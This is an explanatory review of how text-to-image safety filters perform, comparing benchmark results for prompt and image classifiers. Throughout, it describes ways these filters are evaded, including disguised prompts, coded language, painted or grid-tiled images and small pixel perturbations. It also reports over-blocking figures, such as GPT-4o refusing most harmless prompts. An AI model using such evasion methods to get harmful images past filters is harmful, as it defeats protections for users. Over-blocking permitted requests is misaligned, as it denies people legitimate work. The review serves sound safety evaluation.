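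Zhao and colleagues describe two other ways this happens. Generators handle negation poorly, so a sentence saying that something is forbidden may produce a picture of it. Harmless elements can also become offensive in combination, such as when people do something at a funeral that would be acceptable at a party. A filter that checks each element separately will miss the problem.

Chance also matters because generators start from random noise. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) notes that the same prompt can be safe with one random starting point and unsafe with another. Suppose a prompt produces an unsafe picture one time in 20, and 1,000 people submit it. A filter that passes the prompt allows about 50 unsafe pictures, while one that blocks it also prevents about 950 harmless ones. A classifier that uses only the text cannot avoid both errors,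 because the text is the same every time.

Text-based labels can also be too strict. Zhao and colleagues wrote 412 prompts to test social norms and labelled 63% of them unsafe, but at least 84.9% of the pictures generated without a filter passed their image check. Some generators probably failed to draw the offensive combination, and in other cases the image check may have missed it.

### JailbreakDiffBench

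At the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025, Jin, Weng and colleagues presented *JailbreakDiffBench*, which tested prompt and image filters on the same broad policy. The policy covers nine kinds of unsafe prompt, including copyright infringement and disinformation. The filters date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe filters of that generation.

*JailbreakDiffBench* started with 8,797 prompts, most of them from older test sets that labelled them harmful. Five annotators judged each prompt independently, according to the paper's supplement, and a label needed at least three votes. If no label got three, the annotators discussed the prompt until they agreed. They reclassified 36.8% of the prompts as safe or irrelevant. From the rest, the researchers selected 3,750 unsafe prompts, then added 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and 2,000 adversarial ones. The adversarial prompts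 came in two versions, one with nonsense words and one with those words removed.

Jin and colleagues report an overall recall that combines plain and adversarial prompts. The recall figures below for plain prompts are averages of their results for the nine categories, weighted by the number of prompts in each. The F1 scores cover all the prompts.

| Prompt filter | Recall, plain | Recall, adversarial with nonsense | Recall, adversarial without nonsense | False-block rate | F1 |
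|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NSFW-Word-Matcher (word list) | 16.8% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 1.6% | 0.26 |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 76.9% | 98.1% | 93.7% | 14.6% | 0.80 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 45.8% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 2.2% | 0.76 |
| DistilRoBERTa classifier | 20.7% | 79.1% | 77.3% | 1.1% | 0.57 |
| Azure Text Moderation | 17.4% | 63.0% | 58.0% | 0.2% | 0.49 |
| Google Text Moderation | 73.7% | 83.5% | 76.8% | 9.6% | 0.79 |
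| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 29.9% | 70.7% | 69.5% | 0.1% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 98.5% | 87.9% | 13.8% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 69.1% | 97.1% | 84.1% | 6.7% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 99.1% | 87.5% | 54.8% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 84.2% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 28.7% | 0.73 |

Jin and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, which flagged nothing. A recall of zero probably reflects a problem with the test setup.

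Most filters caught more adversarial prompts than plain ones, and much of this is because the two sets cover different subjects. The adversarial prompts come from MMA-Diffusion, a dataset that Wang and colleagues use to test for pornography, while the plain prompts include subjects that some filters were never meant to cover. OpenAI's service caught 69.7% of plain sexual prompts, close to its rate on adversarial prompts, but only 5.1% of copyright prompts. The word list is the clearest exception to the overall pattern, since it caught 30.5% of plain sexual prompts and less than half that share of adversarial ones.

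OpenAI's filter missed some unsafe prompts because its threshold was high. It usually scored unsafe prompts higher than safe ones, and its AUROC of 0.933 was the highest of any filter in the test. But few unsafe prompts scored above the threshold, and only 14 of the 10,000 harmless prompts did.

For the image filters, the researchers used ten generators to make pictures and kept 5,439 that annotators labeled unsafe and 6,000 they labeled safe. The researchers did not report separate results for adversarial prompts.

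| Image filter | Recall | False-block rate | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 0.55 |
| MultiHeaded | 53.5% | 4.2% | 0.68 |
| MultiHeaded, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% | 0.68 |
| Azure Image Moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% | 0.35 |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.08 |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 0.91 |

OpenAI's moderation service correctly classified 89.2% of the images in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, but only 54.2% here. The difference suggests that the choice of images and policy matters as much as the filter.

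Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and MultiHeaded as filters around seven image generators and tested five published methods of disguising prompts. Two of these methods got about half their prompts or more past both filters, but annotators confirmed a harmful picture for only 1.25% to 8% of the prompts. Changes that hide a prompt's meaning from a filter often also prevent the generator from producing the intended picture.

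### Unfamiliar concepts and datasets

Liu and colleagues designed Latent Guard to recognise concepts that were not in its training data. It compares each prompt with a list of forbidden concepts rather than classifying it directly as safe or unsafe. For each concept, it gives more weight to the related parts of the prompt, and it blocks the prompt if any match is close enough. An operator can add a concept to the list without retraining the filter.

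Liu and colleagues trained the filter on 578 concepts and held back another 145. On prompts about the new concepts, accuracy was 86.7%, almost the same as for the old ones. But for this test they had added the 145 new concepts to the filter's list of harmful concepts. The filter could detect newly listed concepts, which is useful but easier than recognising a harm that nobody had listed. When they cut the list to a tenth of its length, accuracy on an outside dataset, Unsafe Diffusion, fell from 79.4% to 54.8%.

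Even with the full list, accuracy was lower on other people's prompts. It was 79.4% on Unsafe Diffusion and 70.1% on a mix of harmless photo captions and I2P's 4,703 prompts from real users. Liu and colleagues adjusted the threshold separately for each dataset, which a company can't do for requests it hasn't seen yet.

A year later, Yang and colleagues retested Latent Guard on equal numbers of I2P prompts and photo captions. It was right 57.3% of the time on ordinary prompts and 61.3% on adversarial ones. To catch 95% of the ordinary unsafe prompts, it would have had to block 85.6% of the harmless captions, compared with 44.5% for OpenAI's moderation service.

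The labels may be largely responsible for the low accuracy. Annotators for *JailbreakDiffBench* reread all of I2P and placed only 18% of its prompts under sexual, violent, shocking, hateful, illegal, harassing or abusive content. Most of the others were about copyright or were harmless. In a balanced test, a filter that flagged exactly that 18% and no captions would be (18% + 100%) / 2 = 59% accurate. Yang and colleagues sampled I2P by category, so the figure for their test could differ somewhat. Some of the harmless-sounding prompts may also produce unsafe pictures, in which case the labels correctly describe the pictures but can't be inferred from the text.

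Yang and colleagues' own detector, which uses signals from inside the generator, scored 91.0% on the ordinary prompts. It had trained on other I2P prompts and photo captions, so it could have learned to distinguish image requests from captions by their style. Its high score is therefore not strong evidence that it recognises harm.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested five safety filters and found that none could identify the full range of risks in its 14 categories. The paper attributes poor performance on new risks to classifiers' dependence on large, fixed training sets. The separate classifiers in *InGuard* graded 89% to 97% of prompts correctly, but their training and test prompts came from the same pipeline. The published scores also combine English and Chinese prompts, so they don't show whether a filter that works in one language also works in the other.

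### Would a larger language model solve the problem?

A larger language model solves much of the vocabulary problem. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, GPT-4o caught 88.2% of copyright prompts and 93.7% of disinformation prompts, while the word list caught 11.5% and 6.3%. GPT-4o needed a written policy but no special training on those categories. It also doesn't have to reduce a prompt to a single similarity score, so adding harmless detail should affect its decision less.

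But GPT-4o blocked 54.8% of harmless prompts. This may be partly because its instructions were to flag references to famous people and copyrighted artwork, which are common in ordinary image requests. GPT-4o may have applied this rule more literally than the annotators did. Adding examples cut false blocks to 28.7% but also lowered recall. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, with examples, had the highest accuracy, at 87.2%. Current language models may well be better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

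Surface cues also seem to matter, even for language models. GPT-4o's recall on adversarial prompts fell from 99.1% to 87.5% after the nonsense words were removed. Those words may have made the prompts look suspicious, but removing them may also have made some prompts less harmful.

The mismatch with the generator remains, and better language understanding can even make it worse. A good language model can distinguish a sentence forbidding something from a request for it, so it may pass a prompt that the generator will turn into a picture of the forbidden thing. Zhao and colleagues built a check for this into their system and tested it with several small language models. The system missed 31% to 33% of the problem prompts with Qwen1.5-1.8B and at most 2% with Llama-3.2-3B. However, they had written the test prompts around the same problem, so the result shows that a language model can allow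 for a known tendency of image generators, but not that it can predict unknown ones.

A larger model also cannot predict from the text which random starting point will produce an unsafe picture. It performs much better when it is given the picture. In JailbreakDiffBench, GPT-4o had similar recall on prompts and pictures (90.8% and 86.4%), but it blocked 54.8% of harmless prompts and only 2.9% of harmless pictures. Part of this gap arose because the instructions for images left out copyright.

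## Why image classifiers miss new styles and subjects

An image filter checks the finished picture, so it doesn't have to predict what a prompt will produce. But it can still fail when the picture is unlike its training examples. This difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. The shift can be in style, as when a filter trained on photographs of nudity receives a nude in the style of an oil painting. It can also be in subject, when an image shows a kind of harm that the training examples left out.

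### Web images and generated images

UnsafeBench lets researchers measure the first kind of shift because it keeps web images separate from generated ones. Qu and colleagues turned the definitions of their eleven categories into 158 search terms, with some help from a language model. They searched for these terms in LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images, and in Lexica, a gallery of generated images mostly from Stable Diffusion, and found 12,932 different images. The annotators discarded 2,786 they couldn't judge, such as blurry pictures, which left 10,146 images, 4,048 of them unsafe. They discarded 29% of the Lexica images and 13% of the web images, so the test leaves out many of the odder pictures that early generators made.

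The annotators' agreement of 0.47 also limits what the scores can show, since a classifier counts as wrong on a disputed image if its answer matches the minority's label. But agreement was similar for web images (0.49) and generated ones (0.46), so disagreement probably doesn't explain much of the difference in their scores.

Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers, all from 2024 or earlier. Five were small classifiers (Q16, MultiHeaded, NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's filter), and three were general vision-language models (LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V). The vision-language models classified each image three times, with differently worded questions, and a majority vote decided the result. GPT-4V's F1 score rose from 0.61 when the question only asked whether the image was safe to 0.68 or 0.71 when it included a definition of the category.

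The generated images were noisier than the web images, their pixel values varied more, and their CLIP embeddings lay in different regions of a two-dimensional plot. The F1 scores for sexual images suggest that several classifiers made more mistakes on the generated images, although these differences alone don't prove that a classifier will.

| Classifier | F1, web images | F1, generated images | Change |
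|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

Training data explain much of this pattern. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained on web images and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images and did better on them. Stable Diffusion's filter uses CLIP, which was also trained on web images. LLaVA's improvement is harder to explain, because its developers didn't train it specifically on generated images. InstructBLIP's overall score across the eleven categories was also higher on generated images (0.589 compared with 0.520), although its score on sexual images was not. GPT-4V's overall score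 hardly changed.

The F1 score also depends on what share of the test images are unsafe. In the sexual category, 69% of the web images were unsafe, compared with 61% of the generated ones. A hypothetical filter that catches 80% of unsafe images and blocks 20% of safe ones in both sets would score 0.85 on the web images and 0.83 on the generated ones. The difference in share therefore accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.106 drop for Stable Diffusion's filter.

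The mix of safe and unsafe images matters much more for hate, where 22% of the web images were unsafe but only 10% of the generated ones. Q16's F1 score fell from 0.641 on the web images to 0.336 on the generated ones, and GPT-4V's fell from 0.556 to 0.254. The hypothetical filter's score would fall from 0.63 to 0.44 even with the same error rates on both sets, so the change in mix could explain over half of both drops.

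### Paintings and grids

Qu and colleagues grouped the images that classifiers had misclassified by similarity and looked at the most typical image in each group. The generated images that classifiers missed often showed nudity or violence in an artistic style, or consisted of several small pictures, usually four or nine, arranged in a grid.

The researchers then tested whether these features caused the misses. They chose 40 realistic web images, half sexual and half violent, that NSFW_Detector and NudeNet or Q16 had classified correctly. For each image, they made six versions that looked increasingly like an oil painting and three that repeated the image in a 2 × 2, 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 grid. They discarded the sets in which the editing had changed the content, leaving 17 originals and 153 variants. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the painting style became stronger and the grid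 became finer.

This is reasonable evidence that style and layout matter, but weak evidence of how much. Seventeen originals, divided between two subjects and three classifiers, are too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers also chose only originals that the classifiers had got right, so the results could only stay the same or get worse. Some originals may have scored only just above the threshold, where almost any edit could have made the classifier miss them.

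Grids are difficult to classify partly because of image size. A common version of CLIP shrinks every image to 224 pixels square before processing it. In a 4 × 4 grid, each copy is 56 pixels wide, which may be too small to show the detail that made the original recognisable.

Qu and colleagues labelled images by their content, whatever the style, but acknowledged that people may disagree about whether a painted nude is unsafe. Some of the misses on artistic images may therefore occur because a classifier's training labels followed a different labelling policy from theirs.

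The size of the effect may also have changed since the test. Lexica's images came mostly from one early family of generators. Newer generators that make convincing photographs may cause fewer misses of this kind, but they may cause other kinds because they can also draw readable documents and diagrams, which are rare in older training sets.

### Why hate scores so much lower than sexual content

The classifiers also did much better on some subjects than others. The table below gives the average F1 score of the classifiers that cover each category, with GPT-4V's score beside it. The last column shows what the hypothetical filter with 80% recall and a 20% false-block rate would score on the same mix of images.

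| Category | Share of images that are unsafe | Average F1 | GPT-4V | Hypothetical filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual | 65% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shocking | 52% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Violence | 42% | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Harassment | 22% | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 19% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Hate | 16% | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The average scores for sexual content and hate differ by 0.41. The hypothetical filter has the same error rates in every category, but its scores for these two differ by 0.27. Much of the apparent weakness on hate may therefore come from the small number of hateful images in the test.

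In the hate category, Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and blocked 16.6% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and blocked 42.5%. Q16 had the higher F1 score, 0.533 to GPT-4V's 0.423, but a company mainly worried about hateful images reaching users would prefer GPT-4V. If the hate category had contained as large a share of unsafe images as the sexual category, the same error rates would have given GPT-4V an F1 score of about 0.82 and Q16 about 0.78.

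Blocking 42.5% of safe images is a serious problem, even though these images came from searches for hateful material and were probably harder to judge than ordinary pictures. Both classifiers also missed some plain Nazi and antisemitic symbols, including a swastika tattoo. Recognising a symbol requires specific knowledge, whereas nudity looks broadly similar across pictures.

Newer models recognise symbols better. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4V flagged 21 of 39 plain images of hate symbols, while GPT-4o flagged all 39. But none of the 15 systems in the study caught even a quarter of the images in which such symbols blended into an ordinary scene.

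### Why tiny pixel changes can flip a verdict

Tiny changes to an image can also alter a classifier's output, even if the image looks the same to a person. A 224 × 224 pixel image has about 150,000 colour values. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. One image has a score of 1, which converts to a 73% probability of being unsafe. Most people wouldn't notice a change of 0.01 in each value, on a scale from 0 to 1. But if every change lowers the score, it falls by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5, to −0.5. That converts to a 38% probability, so a filter with a threshold of 50% passes the image.

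Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. In this example, they would typically move the score by about 0.004. Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave like one when the changes are very small.

Qu and colleagues measured this with robust accuracy, the share of correctly classified images that a classifier still gets right after the pixels change. They tested seven classifiers on three random samples of 500 images, leaving out GPT-4V because the calculations require access to a model's internal values. They applied random noise and three kinds of change designed to cause errors, with no pixel value changing by more than 0.01, and reported the average of the four results.

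The random noise inflates those averages. All five small classifiers kept at least 99.9% of their correct verdicts under noise, which adds about 25 percentage points to each average. The table also gives the average without noise and the lowest result from the three designed changes. Each cell gives the result for web images first and generated images second.

| Classifier | Published average | Average without noise | Lowest result |
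|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q16 | 41.7% / 35.7% | 22.3% / 14.3% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| MultiHeaded | 50.7% / 40.8% | 34.3% / 21.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 41.3% / 35.5% | 21.7% / 14.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| NSFW_Detector | 50.7% / 44.4% | 34.2% / 25.9% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| NudeNet | 29.9% / 29.0% | 6.6% / 5.4% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| LLaVA | 72.5% / 66.6% | 65.1% / 56.8% | 45.8% / 46.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 56.3% / 63.4% | 41.9% / 51.2% | 16.3% / 32.4% |

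In the worst case, the small classifiers misclassified nearly all the images they had first classified correctly. On average, six of the seven classifiers were less robust on generated images. Qu and colleagues found that the small classifiers tended to be less confident about these images, so their scores were closer to the threshold and a smaller change could push them across it.

The researchers concluded that classifiers built on large pre-trained models are more robust than small ones trained from scratch. That is plausible, but NudeNet was the only classifier in the test trained from scratch, and its design also differs from the others.

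These results matter most when someone can alter an image before it reaches the filter, as with a photograph that a user uploads for editing. They matter less for the final check on generated images in a service like ChatGPT, because each image goes straight from the generator to the filter before the user can change its pixels.

### Subjects outside the training data

*T2I-RiskyPrompt*, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, shows how filters handle subjects that are new to them. The researchers read the policies of seven companies and defined 14 types of risky content in six groups: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activity, copyright infringement and politics. They collected 12,251 prompts from older datasets, language models and descriptions of web images, then used language models to rewrite the prompts so that each described its subject clearly.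 After removing near-duplicates and prompts that failed to produce the intended content, they had 6,432 prompts and 20,792 risky images. They also noted which visible details made the images risky.

The researchers tested Q16, NSFW_Detector and several vision-language models only on risky images, so the accuracy they report is the same as recall. The table gives results for eight of the 14 types. Qwen2.5-VL is an open vision-language model, tested here in its 32-billion-parameter version. It received only the category's definition in one test and a description of the risky details the researchers had noted in the other.

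| Type of image | Q16 | NSFW_Detector | Qwen2.5-VL, definition | Qwen2.5-VL, details |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit pornography | 10.5% | 97.8% | 90.6% | 84.7% |
| Bloody content | 88.5% | 2.2% | 90.5% | 85.2% |
| Terrifying content | 94.8% | 1.9% | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| Drug crimes | 83.3% | 0.9% | 91.9% | 96.6% |
| Illegal trade | 21.4% | 22.7% | 5.2% | 88.2% |
| Logos | 0.2% | 0.3% | 9.4% | 96.3% |
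| Cartoon characters | 10.3% | 0.5% | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| Political figures | 32.8% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| Average of all 14 types | 47.9% | 17.1% | 72.8% | 89.5% |

The two older classifiers did well on subjects close to their training data and missed nearly everything else. Qwen2.5-VL covered far more subjects without special training, but it still missed most images of logos and illegal trade. A logo is harmless by itself, and whether it breaks the policy depends on who has permission to use it. Pictures of illegal trade may show only two people exchanging cash in a dark alley, and the definition of illegal trade includes unauthorised sales but no description of what they look like.

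Describing the details to the model solved most of this problem, though doing so would be harder in practice than in the test. The details came from the researchers' notes on what each prompt produced, so the model had a description of what to look for in each image. A filter in ordinary use would have to check for every possible detail at once. The test also included no safe images, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%.

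Zhang and colleagues also added filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one risky image in two attempts. Without a filter, 79.0% did. NSFW_Detector reduced this to 66.2% and Q16 to 51.0%, while a trained prompt filter reduced it to 17.0% and a word list to 11.9%. Using all four together reduced it to 8.9%.

The researchers concluded that risks are easier to detect in prompts than in images, but their test favours prompt filters. They built the word list from the prompts they tested it on, including the names of the logos, cartoon characters and political figures. They had also rewritten the prompts to make the risky content explicit. An existing word list did far worse on other people's prompts in JailbreakDiffBench. The comparison also used image filters that were never meant to cover most of the 14 types.

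Changing the generator can also cause a distribution shift. Given explicit prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced explicit pornography 97.6% of the time, compared with 20.8% for PixArt-alpha, a later model. Some newer generators produce suggestive images instead. A filter behind such a generator will receive fewer obvious cases and a larger share of borderline ones, so its miss rate may rise.

### What newer filters have improved

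Most filters from 2025 and 2026 are based on vision-language models. The best of them score higher than GPT-4V did on UnsafeBench, but some newer models do no better or do worse. GPT-4V had an F1 score of 0.717 on the fifth of UnsafeBench that Qu and colleagues set aside for testing. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested newer models on 2,037 UnsafeBench images, also about a fifth. Shieldstral scored 0.752, GuardReasoner-Omni 0.818 and PerceptGuard, the paper's own model, 0.847. SingGuard scored 0.717, Nemotron 0.354 and Qwen3-Omni, a general model, 0.233.

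Some of the improvement may come from training on images from the same dataset. LLaVA scored 0.844 on UnsafeBench's test images after Qu and colleagues trained it on the other four-fifths of the dataset. Any newer filter trained on that four-fifths would have a similar advantage.

For sexual images, errors still vary greatly between filters. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on UnsafeBench's 1,054 images in this category. They work for a company that sells a competing filter, so the table leaves out their product. The false-block rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

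| Filter | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-block rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FalconsAI | 40.7% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 7% |
| Freepik | 76.1% | 86.8% | 0.81 | 21% |
| NudeNet | 78.2% | 74.0% | 0.76 | 51% |
| LlavaGuard | 83.0% | 86.2% | 0.85 | 25% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 93.6% | 65.0% | 0.77 | about 90% |

ShieldGemma 2 had the highest recall, but only because it blocked nearly everything. A filter that blocked all 1,054 images would have had a slightly higher F1 score, 0.79. NudeNet had almost the same F1 score as ShieldGemma 2, yet it missed more than three times as many unsafe images and blocked far fewer safe ones. (It scored 0.76 here and 0.62 in the test by Qu and colleagues, probably because Panchal and colleagues used a version that looks for body parts rather than classifying the whole image.)

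The result for ShieldGemma 2 may reflect the test settings as much as the model. Google reported an F1 score of 0.642 for the same category, and Panchal and colleagues suggest that a different threshold or instruction could explain the gap. Their figures for the model also conflict. They report that it missed 93 unsafe images in a subset of pictures containing text, but only 44 in the whole category.

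Harmful text inside a picture is still difficult for image classifiers to detect. Panchal and colleagues found 25 unsafe images whose harm lay mainly in the text, and LlavaGuard caught 14 of them. The sample is tiny, but a filter that recognises bodies and objects can easily miss a sexual message written over an ordinary photograph.

*FVH-Bench* tests filters on a larger group of images that look harmless until someone reads them, such as forged records, fake app screens, diagrams that explain dangerous procedures, and posters with unsafe medical advice. It uses 500 generated images that people confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same kinds, so a filter can't succeed by blocking every diagram or document.

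Most of the specialised filters did badly. LlavaGuard caught 1.6% of the harmful images, ImageGuard 20.4% and Shieldstral 44.0%. ShieldGemma 2 caught 5.6% and blocked 5.5% of the harmless images, so it barely distinguished harmful images from harmless ones. Llama Guard 4, which *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes as Meta's 12-billion-parameter classifier for text and images, caught 14.6% from the image alone and 43.0% when it also received the prompt. The prompt can reveal the purpose of a document that looks ordinary.

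General models did better, given a policy that covered all ten kinds of risk in the test. Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, caught 49.8% of the harmful images, and GPT-5.4 caught 62.6%. Other researchers have started to replace older classifiers with general models. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses Qwen3-VL to grade images because NudeNet and Q16 can't recognise categories such as propaganda or copyright infringement.

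In FVH-Bench, asking more specific questions raised recall to 80.4% for Qwen3-VL and 90.8% for GPT-5.4. The questions covered five ways an image can support harm, such as fabricating evidence or guiding a dangerous action. For each one, the model checked whether the relevant content was present, whether the harm was substantial and whether the picture supported it. It also checked for context that made the image harmless, such as a warning. This used an average of 1.57 model calls per image instead of one. Neither model blocked any of the 200 harmless images, although a sample of that size can't rule out a false-block rate of around 1%. The same researchers wrote both the questions and the test, so recall may be lower on harmful documents that don't fit their five types.

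## Miss rates when people write the prompts and judge the images

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the prompts and images, usually from existing datasets, search engines or language models. Volunteers may think of prompts that researchers don't. In Adversarial Nibbler, a public competition that began in 2023, volunteers looked for prompts that seemed harmless but produced unsafe images. The generators and classifiers it tested are now old, but the published counts are detailed enough to calculate miss rates for both prompts and images.

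### How Adversarial Nibbler worked

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. If an image looked harmful, the participant could submit it with the prompt and answer questions about the kind of harm, the group it targeted and how the prompt had produced it. Altogether, 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of those people submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs.

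Five professional raters with safety training, from a pool of 14, then judged each pair. They marked the image safe, unsafe or unsure, then did the same for the prompt. The researchers mixed in examples with known answers to check the raters' work. On average, the raters gave the expected answer for 92% of these images but 82% of these prompts, which suggests prompts are harder to judge.

The researchers compared the raters' verdicts with those of proprietary classifiers, five for text and seven for images, each trained to detect particular harms. A prompt counted as flagged if any text classifier gave it a high probability of harm, and an image if any image classifier gave it more than 50%. Combining classifiers this way gives recall at least as high as using any one of them at the same threshold, but it also blocks every harmless item that any of them wrongly flags.

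### The miss rates for prompts and images

Quaye and colleagues published each result as a share of all pairs. The last two rows of this table are calculated from those shares.

| | Prompts | Images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe, caught | 14.8% | 60.6% |
| Unsafe, missed | 32.8% | 9.9% |
| Safe, blocked | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Safe, passed | 43.9% | 25.7% |
| Miss rate | 69% | 14% |
| False-block rate | 16% | 13% |

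The miss rate for prompts is 32.8 / (32.8 + 14.8), or 69%. For images, it is 9.9 / (9.9 + 60.6), or 14%. The image classifiers therefore missed a much smaller share of unsafe items and blocked a slightly smaller share of safe ones.

Of the unsafe prompts that the text classifiers missed, 86.7% had produced an image that the raters also judged unsafe. However, the raters judged each prompt just after judging its image, with the image still on the screen. They may have called some prompts unsafe because of the image, which the text classifiers did not have. If so, the 69% miss rate would overstate how often the classifiers failed to detect unsafe wording.

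The 69% miss rate also leaves out prompts that the raters judged safe. The text classifiers passed 657 of these, and 64.1% of those 657 produced unsafe images. If every prompt with an unsafe image counts as unsafe, as in OpenAI's April 2026 test, the classifiers passed about 858 of 1,073 unsafe prompts, a miss rate of 80%. This rate comes from the same classifiers and the same pairs, but it measures how well the text predicts the image.

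The results also vary by type of harm. Each row of the next table covers the pairs in which at least two raters saw that harm in the image, so a pair can appear in more than one row.

| Harm in the image | Pairs | Prompt miss rate | Image miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual | 805 | 79% | 0.5% |
| Violence | 259 | 61% | 41% |
| Other | 96 | 60% | 68% |
| Stereotypes and bias | 21 | 57% | 76% |
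| Hate | 12 | 50% | 70% |

The image classifiers caught nearly every sexual image but missed two-fifths of the violent ones. Their overall miss rate of 14% is low largely because more than half the pairs were sexual. If the unsafe images had been half sexual and half violent, the same classifiers would have missed about 21%. The bias and hate figures come from too few images to be reliable, but they are consistent with UnsafeBench, where classifiers also did much worse on hate than on sexual content.

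The order is reversed for prompts, where sexual content has the highest miss rate. A sexual picture is easy to recognise, but the prompt behind it may contain no sexual words. The text classifiers missed 91% of the unsafe prompts that at least two raters said used coded language, while the image classifiers missed only 1% of the unsafe images from such prompts.

Quaye and colleagues also tested three publicly available classifiers on the submitted pairs. The first, Perspective API, scores comments for toxicity, insults and threats. The second was trained on 19,604 Reddit posts to detect inappropriate text, and the third is Stable Diffusion's image filter.

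| Classifier | What it checked | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Perspective API | prompts | 99% | 0% |
| Inappropriate-text classifier | prompts | 39% | 48% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | images | 60% | 4% |

Perspective API missed almost everything because it detects insults and threats, which people rarely include when asking for a picture. The Reddit classifier had a much lower miss rate than the proprietary group, but it blocked nearly half of the safe prompts. Stable Diffusion's filter covers only sexual content, which explains many of its misses.

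### Why the rates don't apply to other prompts

Participants submitted only the prompt-image pairs they considered failures, which covered about one in ten of the prompts they tried. Classifiers labeled the other prompts but people did not, so nobody can calculate a miss rate for them. The generators had some safety filtering of their own, so participants may never have seen the images that were easiest to catch. The competition also awarded points for each rater who judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe, which encouraged participants to look for prompts that a text classifier would pass.

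One participant supplied 566 pairs, about 37% of the total. Quaye and colleagues used only a random sample of this person's pairs in some analyses, but the counts behind the miss rates add up to the full dataset, so they include all 566 pairs. This person's interests could therefore have changed the results considerably. There were about 1,070 unsafe images, and the classifiers missed about 150. Suppose 500 of the unsafe images came from this participant and were sexual images that the classifiers always caught. The miss rate for everyone else's images would then be 150 / 570, or 26%, almost twice the published rate.

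The miss rate also depends on the voting rule. An item counted as safe if at least three of the five raters called it safe, and as unsafe otherwise. An image with two votes for "safe", one for "unsafe" and two for "unsure" therefore counted as unsafe, although only one rater had called it unsafe. If the researchers had instead required three "unsafe" votes to count an image as unsafe, that image would have counted as safe, and a classifier that passed it would have been right. The miss rate would probably have been lower, since classifiers are more likely to pass borderline images than obviously unsafe ones.

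Participants and raters also disagreed about what was harmful. Participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 pairs, but at least three raters saw them in only three pairs. For sexual content, the counts were closer, at 821 and 769. The competition's organisers had expected disagreement. According to an earlier paper on its design, *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), they planned to release every rater's verdict rather than set a single definition of "safe", so other researchers can apply a different voting rule.

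Participants' backgrounds may explain part of this gap. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that more than 70% of the first round's participants were in North America or Europe, and none were in Africa. The organisers therefore held the second round mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, from October 2023 to January 2024. It had 111 participants, 83 of them from the region, and added about 3,000 examples. Some participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because people in their communities associate cats with witchcraft. A rater who didn't know this would probably have marked the image as safe.

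### Students in Ghana, Nigeria and India

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) followed this approach on a much larger scale, with students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. At least 524 students submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs that they considered harmful, and university staff checked the submissions. The students used nearly the same website as the Nibbler participants, with seven generators, including versions of Imagen and Stable Diffusion. The generators were older models, but the researchers tested the images with a newer filter, Google's ShieldGemma 2.

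ShieldGemma 2 passed 55.5% of the images. If every submitted image was truly unsafe, this is its miss rate.

| Harm reported by the student | Share that ShieldGemma 2 passed |
|---|---:|
| Violent or graphic content | 48.8% |
| Stereotypes and bias | 50.0% |
| Other | 51.2% |
| Hate or harassment | 55.9% |
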